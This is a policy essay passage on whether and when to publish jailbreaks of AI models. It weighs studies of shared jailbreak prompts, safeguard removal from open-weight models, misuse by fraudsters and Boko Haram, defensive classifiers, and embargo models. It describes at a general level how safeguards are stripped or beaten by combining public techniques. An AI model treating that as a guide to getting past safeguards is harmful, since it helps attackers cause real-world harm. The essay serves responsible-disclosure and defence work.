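Many jailbreaks spread without any help from researchers. For *Do Anything Now* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, and traced them to 131 communities. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days.

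The study is good evidence that people reuse and improve published prompts. But it counted prompts and did not measure how often they were used to commit crimes. Many of the people sharing them were probably curious or bored.

BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels. It found discussions of both jailbreaks and uncensored models, which don't need jailbreaking.

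### Whether attackers need a jailbreak at all

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish stripped the safeguards from an open-weight Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. People who can't do this themselves can download a model that somebody else has already stripped.

The case against publishing a jailbreak is weaker when an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would be just as useful to an attacker. Publication still carries a risk for the most capable hosted models, because the best open-weight models are some months behind them.

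Attackers don't always choose the tool that seems best in theory. Boko Haram paid for subscriptions to several hosted chatbots and trained people to get around their safeguards, even though open-weight models were available. A hosted chatbot is easy to use from a phone or cheap laptop. If an alternative exists, attackers could have managed without a jailbreak, but they might not have bothered.

| Evidence | Did people misuse jailbroken models? | Did they use a published technique? | Did the harm depend on publication? |
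|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with former Boko Haram members | Yes, by their own account | Unknown; trainers taught them | Unknown |
| The fraudster's files found by Trend Micro | Yes, with records of what he did | No published source identified | Probably not; he had other tools |
| Trim's guide and hacking tool | Probably; he built a product on jailbreaks | Yes, but he wrote the guide himself | Not on researchers publishing |
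| The companies' threat reports | They show serious misuse, but less about jailbreaks | Not established by these cases | Unknown |
| Shen and colleagues' study of prompts | It shows sharing, not harm | Yes, people reused and improved prompts | Not measured |

### Why it is hard to blame a publication

Attacks are hard to trace to published papers because criminals don't say where they got their ideas. A prompt may use a technique that appears in a paper, but its writer may have copied it from a forum user who invented it independently. The prompt may also have gone through dozens of rewrites before an investigator finds it.

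The evidence is also scattered. AI companies have users' conversations, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers like Juelich have interviews. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that nobody has a safe way to combine this evidence. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share it. DW notes that security agencies often don't release information about how attackers used AI.

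The lack of a proven case of harm is weak evidence that publication is safe. If a terrorist copied a prompt from a research paper, the public would probably never find out.

### How published attacks help defenders

The benefits are easier to measure, because researchers can test a defence before and after adapting it to an attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether a company could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They started from known attack strategies, had an AI model generate many similar prompts, and used these to train or adjust five defences.

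The best defence was a classifier that checked users' requests. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15. Both reductions are large, but the gap between them matters because attackers change their prompts once the old ones stop working.

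The following year, Anthropic's researchers built on similar ideas in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They tested a Claude model on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, many based on attacks known to work. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also slightly increased the number of harmless requests blocked and made the model about 24% more expensive to run.

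The classifier that Anthropic trained to block the jailbreak in Amazon's report suggests that the approach also works outside the laboratory.

All this shows that defenders need examples of attacks, but not necessarily public ones. Amazon had reported its jailbreak privately. Anthropic also learns from attacks that nobody has reported. After a hacker used Claude against Mexican government networks, an Anthropic representative said the company feeds examples of malicious activity back into its models, according to a news report reposted in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026).

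Public examples of attacks mainly help people who wouldn't be given private ones. Peng and colleagues could build their test because other researchers had published the strategies. Universities and small developers also rely on published attacks, as do the many researchers who have used the 2023 attack code to compare defences.

### FAR.AI's test of old techniques

FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four leading models used mostly public techniques. The team collected 67 of these from papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of its own (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, the team tried 1,000 random ones and 500 that experts had put together.

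It defined a universal jailbreak as a combination that worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
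| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The zero results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't prove that the models are secure. Even if about four in every thousand random combinations worked, a test of 1,000 could plausibly find none. FAR.AI also left out automated attacks that learn from a model's answers, including the 2023 attack and the UK institute's. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

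People who favour open publication can cite these results. The techniques are already public, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. Keeping one more such technique secret would hardly protect users of Grok or Gemini. Two companies had also defended their models against these attacks using public methods.

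But people who favour restraint can point out that the other two companies hadn't fixed the problem, even though many of the techniques had been public long enough for every developer to test them. Publication had also given attackers many components for building new attacks. FAR.AI expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. However, the general mechanism can still work in a new prompt.

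On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Knowing which techniques to combine therefore mattered far more than having the list. A researcher can name well-known techniques with little risk, but should be much more careful about publishing a combination that works. FAR.AI gave the complete transcripts only to the affected companies.

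The results also suggest that publishing an attack leads to better defences when companies work on the weaknesses it reveals. Davies says that safeguards have improved mainly because companies have invested in them, not because models have become smarter. In a competition that his team ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while safeguards in the other areas stayed about as weak or got worse.

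### What disclosure did to software patches and attacks

Economists have better data on software, where they can often date a flaw's publication and its patch. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq. They found that vendors became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public.

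If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw is secret, the patch will take 100 days on average. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. Real vendors don't work at such a steady rate, but the example illustrates the size of the effect.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. The slower response is some evidence in favour of coordinators, though CERT/CC may have received different kinds of flaws.

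*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) is especially relevant to model-agnostic attacks because it covers flaws that several vendors shared. Vendors patched faster when more companies had the same flaw, even if some of those companies weren't competitors. One likely reason is that any of them could reveal the flaw by releasing a patch first.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks using honeypots, decoy computers that record break-in attempts. Attacks fell at first when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, but jumped and then gradually declined when the patch itself revealed a secret flaw. On average, flaws that were both public and patched attracted the most attacks, probably because attackers could study the patch and knew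 that many users hadn't installed it.

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million real computers for attacks on flaws that weren't yet public. These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, which supports Rauch's earlier argument that attackers may know about a flaw long before an honest finder does. But once the flaws became public, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000, so secrecy had protected most people, though not the few the first attackers targeted.

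*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) makes the most direct comparison between flaws disclosed in full and flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier, spread faster and reach more targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. The effect was greater when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because defenders were busy.

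Together, these studies suggest that publication makes both vendors and attackers act sooner. A short embargo would therefore help if the vendor used it to prepare a patch, and a deadline would keep the vendor under pressure to finish it.

### How far this applies to jailbreaks

The finding about pressure on vendors probably applies only partly to AI companies. Like the vendors in these studies, AI companies care about embarrassment, but those vendors were mostly dealing with flaws they could fix completely.

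The jump in attacks after a patch should be much smaller for hosted models, because their developers don't release the patch for attackers to study. Even a short embargo can therefore be useful to a company.

Attackers can switch between chatbots more easily than between software flaws. A thief who wants to break into a particular bank needs a flaw in something that bank uses, while someone who wants help with a weapon can use any model that answers. Juelich told the Washington Examiner, "We are only as strong as the weakest one." If publication leads three companies to fix a jailbreak but a fourth leaves it open, the attacker may lose very little.

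The software studies relied on decoy computers, which don't record what people type into a chatbot, so only AI companies could repeat those studies for jailbreaks. When a researcher publishes a prompt, a company could search its logs for close copies of the prompt, and for harmful answers to them, in the weeks before and after publication. For comparison, it could run the same search for similar prompts that researchers had reported privately at about the same time.

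The companies would also need to count all the harmful answers their models gave, not only those produced by the published prompt. If the total stayed the same, people had probably switched from one jailbreak to another. If the total rose after publication but not after the private reports, that would be much better evidence of harm than any case so far. The companies could publish these counts without revealing any prompts or conversations.

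## When staged release is worth its cost

AI companies haven't published counts like these, so people who find an attack have to guess how much harm and benefit its release would bring. Many of them compromise by releasing it in stages. Staged release became prominent in AI in 2019, when OpenAI used it for its language model GPT-2.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company released a much smaller version with a technical paper, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security.

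OpenAI knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped few organisations would do so at first and that the field would use the delay to discuss what to publish. In May it said it would release larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. It would also share the largest versions early with selected partners, which is a form of vetted access.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
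|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had rebuilt GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI evidence it couldn't have had in February. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model.

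The nine months did less for defence. OpenAI built a program that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. The *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. An embargo gives defenders time, but they may not find a defence before it ends.

After the August release, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the full model and published it before OpenAI did. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues said that the computing cost about $50,000 and that the students had no earlier experience with language models. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy. But the students had started from the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, so the job was easy partly because of what others had already published.

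Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because the work was easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, called this a rewriting of history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He worried that companies would start to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they held anything back.

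According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later compared the decision to stage GPT-2's release to a financial trade, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

Brundage is right that the lack of disasters doesn't make the caution foolish, since OpenAI couldn't have known in February what it knew in November. But if a company repeatedly warns about dangers that don't appear, people will be less likely to listen to its next warning. Some critics in 2019 already suspected a publicity stunt.

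### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 argument borrowed heavily from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought this was a mistake. Claims such as "attackers will find it anyway" and "defenders need to know" are often true of software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers have to check them separately in each field.

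Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers gain from publication. Attackers gain less if they would discover the method themselves or get it from each other, or if they couldn't use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

Different parts of a publication help different people. A working jailbreak prompt helps almost anyone, while the general idea mainly helps people who could have built the attack but hadn't thought of it.

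Defenders gain more from publication if they didn't already know about the problem and if publication gets more people working on it. They also need an effective solution that they can distribute easily. Software flaws usually have such solutions. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives less protection.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to do worse because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. A program could try to detect fake voices, but it might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real voices, and attackers could train their systems to evade it.

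They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the wider benefits of open science, such as faster progress and more scrutiny of laboratories' work, so a paper could harm security by their analysis and still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about people misusing AI, and only part of their argument applies to attacks on AI models. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change its safeguards centrally, which they count in favour of publication. But the developer can rarely stop a jailbreak completely, and if the jailbreak helps someone make a weapon, the victims can't protect themselves by installing an update.

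AI agents have also changed the Goldilocks zone since 2020. They let less skilled people turn a published description into a working attack, so publishing one now helps more attackers. They are also likely to help attackers find methods on their own, which makes secrecy less useful. Which effect is larger probably depends on the attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to choose the rule they would like the whole field to follow, because otherwise everyone can justify publishing by saying that others will. This makes sense at the start of an embargo, but once somebody has published the method, the others should end their embargo because it no longer protects anyone.

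### A simple calculation for embargoes

The calculation below is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and their only purpose is to show which facts matter most.

Suppose a researcher has reported an attack to the affected companies and is choosing between publishing now and waiting T days. Let h be the harm per day once the method is public. Let b be the daily benefit to defenders who will learn of the method only when it is published, such as small developers and university researchers. Let r be the daily rate at which hostile people rediscover the method, so 1/r is the average number of days before one does.

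The chance that no attacker has found the method after t days is e^(−rt). Adding up these chances over the whole embargo gives (1 − e^(−rT))/r, the expected number of days on which attackers don't have it. Each of those days avoids h of harm, while each day of the embargo costs defenders b. The embargo is therefore worthwhile if:

h(1 − e^(−rT))/r > bT

With h = 10, b = 2 and an embargo of 90 days, waiting forgoes 180 units of benefit. If attackers rediscover the method about once every 30 days, waiting avoids 285 units of harm, so the researcher should wait. If they rediscover it about once every 10 days, waiting avoids only 100 units, so the researcher shouldn't wait the full 90 days. The harm avoided equals the benefit lost when rediscovery happens about once every 18 days.

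A shorter embargo can be worthwhile even when a 90-day one isn't. Each extra day avoids 10 units of harm if attackers still don't have the method, and gives up 2 units of benefit whether they have it or not. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that they don't have it is above 20%. If h is the daily harm avoided, b is the daily benefit given up, and r is the daily rate at which attackers acquire the method, the best embargo length is ln(h/b)/r days, or zero if b is at least as large as h.

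| Average time to hostile rediscovery | Harm avoided by waiting 90 days | Benefit lost by waiting 90 days | Best length of embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100 | 180 | 16 days |
| 18 days | About 180 | 180 | 29 days |
| 30 days | 285 | 180 | 48 days |
| 60 days | 466 | 180 | 97 days |

With these numbers, it is worth withholding a method for about two weeks even if attackers would find it in ten days. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear may have an h below b, in which case the researcher can publish it at once.

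Nobody knows r for a real jailbreak. GPT-2 is a rough comparison, since more than five groups rebuilt it in about six months, or at least one about every five weeks. But these groups had a technical paper to follow and weren't trying to hurt anyone. A researcher could get a better estimate by giving a few skilled colleagues the same public papers that attackers have and seeing how long they take to find the method.

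### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that one hostile rediscovery does as much harm as publication. That is too pessimistic if the attacker keeps the method secret, as a careful criminal would. If a secret rediscovery does only a tenth as much daily harm as publication, a 90-day embargo avoids 820 units of harm, even if attackers find the method in ten days on average. The benefit of an embargo therefore depends heavily on whether attackers share what they find, and forums for trading jailbreaks suggest that many do.

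Staged release also assumes that no attacker has the method on the first day. If criminals are already using it widely, an embargo only keeps defenders uninformed.

The most important assumption is that publication doesn't speed up the fix. Suppose a company working in private would finish a complete fix in 90 days, after which both h and b fall to zero. With rediscovery about once in 30 days, attackers have the method for an average of 61.5 days during the embargo and do 615 units of harm. If the researcher publishes at once and the fix still takes 90 days, attackers do 900 units of harm and defenders gain 180, for a net harm of 720. The embargo is better by 105 units, as before.

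Now suppose public pressure makes the company work two and a half times as fast, as it seems to have done with software vendors, so the fix takes 36 days. The net harm from publishing at once then falls to 288, less than half that of the embargo. In this example, publishing at once is better if it brings the fix forward by more than about 13 days.

This is a strong argument for publishing early, but it probably applies less to jailbreaks, because an AI company can't write a complete fix in 36 days if nobody knows how. A researcher can also create some of the same pressure by setting a firm publication date, without giving attackers anything in the meantime. If that makes the company work almost as fast, the embargo is again the better choice.

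The calculation also changes when a company can block the attack quickly. If that takes two weeks, waiting that long prevents 112 units of harm and causes 28. After that h is much lower, so further silence harms defenders as much as before but protects far fewer people. An embargo should therefore last about as long as companies normally need to respond, and end on schedule even if one of them hasn't finished.

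### Open-weight models that nobody can update

For a hosted model, an embargo can prevent harm. If the company uses the time to cut h from 10 to 1, publishing on day 90 causes a tenth of the daily harm that publishing on the first day would have caused.

For an open-weight model, a fixed embargo mostly postpones harm, because copies people have already downloaded will be as vulnerable on day 90 as on day one. A second embargo would delay the harm again without making those copies safer.

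Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building. The problem is worse with open-weight models in one respect, because building owners wanted better locks, while someone who keeps an old model for its weak safeguards has no reason to replace it.

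Postponing harm can still be useful. A business that runs an open-weight chatbot for its customers could use the time to add a classifier or switch to another model. But a jailbreak that works only on an open-weight model usually provides little uplift, so h is low and a long embargo isn't needed.

A model-agnostic attack may work on both hosted and open-weight models. The researcher should base the length of the embargo on how long the hosted services need, since they can make the best use of the time. Waiting for every open-weight copy to disappear would delay publication indefinitely.

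### Vetted access and permanent withholding

Vetted access means giving the method to approved defenders but not the public. Companies restrict their models' dangerous abilities in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

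Vetted access reduces the calculated loss from waiting but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose the approved defenders account for three quarters of b. The loss from a 90-day wait then falls from 180 to 45. If leaks raise the rate at which attackers get the method from about once in 30 days to once in 20, the harm avoided falls from 285 to 198. The overall gain is 153, compared with 105 for an embargo without vetted access. If leaks doubled the original rate, the two options would be about equal.

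This favours vetted access quite strongly, provided the people who get the method use it. If the researcher approves only large companies that already had the report, b doesn't fall.

Permanent withholding is harder to justify for a whole method. If attackers rediscover the method at a rate of once in 30 days, the harm avoided can never exceed h/r, or 300, because they will eventually find it. The loss from withholding grows by 2 every day and reaches 300 after 150 days. But if attackers who rediscover the method keep it to themselves and do much less harm than publication would, each extra day of withholding avoids most of the harm, and withholding could remain worthwhile for as long as the attack works.

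A researcher can decide separately for each artefact, since h and b differ between them. If a jailbroken model has produced working instructions for a weapon, the instructions could do enormous harm and hardly any defender needs them, so the researcher should never publish them. Small developers can learn a lot from a description of the method, so withholding that permanently would be a much greater loss. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar division when it described its 2026 attack but withheld the code. Publishing part of an attack may raise r for the rest, because it gives attackers something to work from.

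### Objections to secrecy

Staged release tends to favour large companies. They hear about an attack first, have staff to act on it, and can tell customers they were protected before their smaller competitors were. They also gain if the public never learns how badly their safeguards failed. A firm end date limits this advantage, and so does sending small developers a general warning and defensive advice on the day the large companies get the details. Some advantage will remain, but small developers would also be at a disadvantage if everything were published at once, because they would get the method at the same time as attackers and have fewer people to respond.

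Vetting also excludes outsiders. In 2019 OpenAI's four named research partners were American universities or institutes. The Brown group, also at an American university, tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers about technical details but couldn't reach them. It released its own copy of the model without staging. Excluding capable people is unfair to them, and it can also make an embargo fail sooner.

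*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for reporting unflattering findings. A board could also choose who gets early access to attacks, but it would need clear criteria and quick decisions, because someone approved on day 80 of a 90-day embargo gains very little. Some good researchers would still fail the vetting, which is easier to defend if they have to wait a few weeks than if they never get access.

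Withheld material can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the parameters, but somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A leak like that makes the whole model available to everyone. A working jailbreak prompt is even easier to leak, since it can fit in a short message.

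Because attacks can leak, embargoes should be short and groups small, but the risk doesn't justify giving up on secrecy. Even 12 days would have been long enough for companies to block the printed strings in the 2023 attack. The group should also prepare a public warning in advance, so that it can be released within hours of a leak.

### The December 2026 findings in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased AI models. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

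These are flaws in mathematics, not jailbreaks, but they raise the same question about publication. They affect far more organisations than the companies could warn individually.

On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive American systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

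The case for secrecy is much stronger here than for most jailbreaks because a replacement already exists. A bank can start replacing its encryption without knowing how the attack works, so withholding the method does little harm to defenders, and b is low in the calculation. But a developer that learns only that its chatbot has a jailbreak usually has no finished replacement to install. The nearest equivalent is for its customers to switch to a chatbot that resists the attack, if there is one.

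Withholding the names of the affected algorithms does more harm, because defenders need to know what to replace first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects conflicting advice from two experts. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a private briefing, told people to assume that two widely used kinds of cryptography, RSA and elliptic curves, were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, working from the public warning, thought that common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, but that RSA might do as a stopgap. An organisation that can't replace everything at once would act differently depending on whom it believed.

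Valsorda's reasoning also shows how much an expert can infer from a warning. If he is right, attackers could have reached the same conclusion, and keeping the names secret mainly inconvenienced defenders. But he worked out only where the weakness probably is, and working out how to exploit it is presumably much harder.

News of Anthropic's cryptography findings had started to leak before the warning. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that some of the rumours were wrong, and that people said "cracked" when, as far as he knew, nobody had cracked anything. An early official statement can correct such rumours without revealing the method.

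Anthropic had handled two earlier findings differently. In July 2026 it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither affected any system in use, so delaying publication would have postponed little harm. Publishing also let other people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out that researchers can just share the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and let anyone run it.

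British officials have confirmed that the December findings are real, which is useful because they don't sell AI models. But the public can't judge how severe the weaknesses are, or how long the companies and the government knew about them before warning anyone. Telling the government first was reasonable, since it runs many of the systems most at risk. But this also told an intelligence agency, the NSA, about weaknesses it might want to exploit. The NSA's quick public warning would be more reassuring if the companies had said when they first told the government.

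The joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods. A fixed 90-day delay would be too short, because many organisations will need years to replace their encryption. But the companies can't count on keeping the methods secret that long, because they expect rivals to make progress and note that "American labs are not the only research labs". They could publish the names of the affected algorithms first, and set dates for reviewing whether to release more.

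The methods could still do harm after everyone has switched. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Nobody can add better encryption to a message an adversary has already copied, just as nobody can update an open-weight model on someone else's computer. A delay helps protect those messages only if their contents become less sensitive over time.
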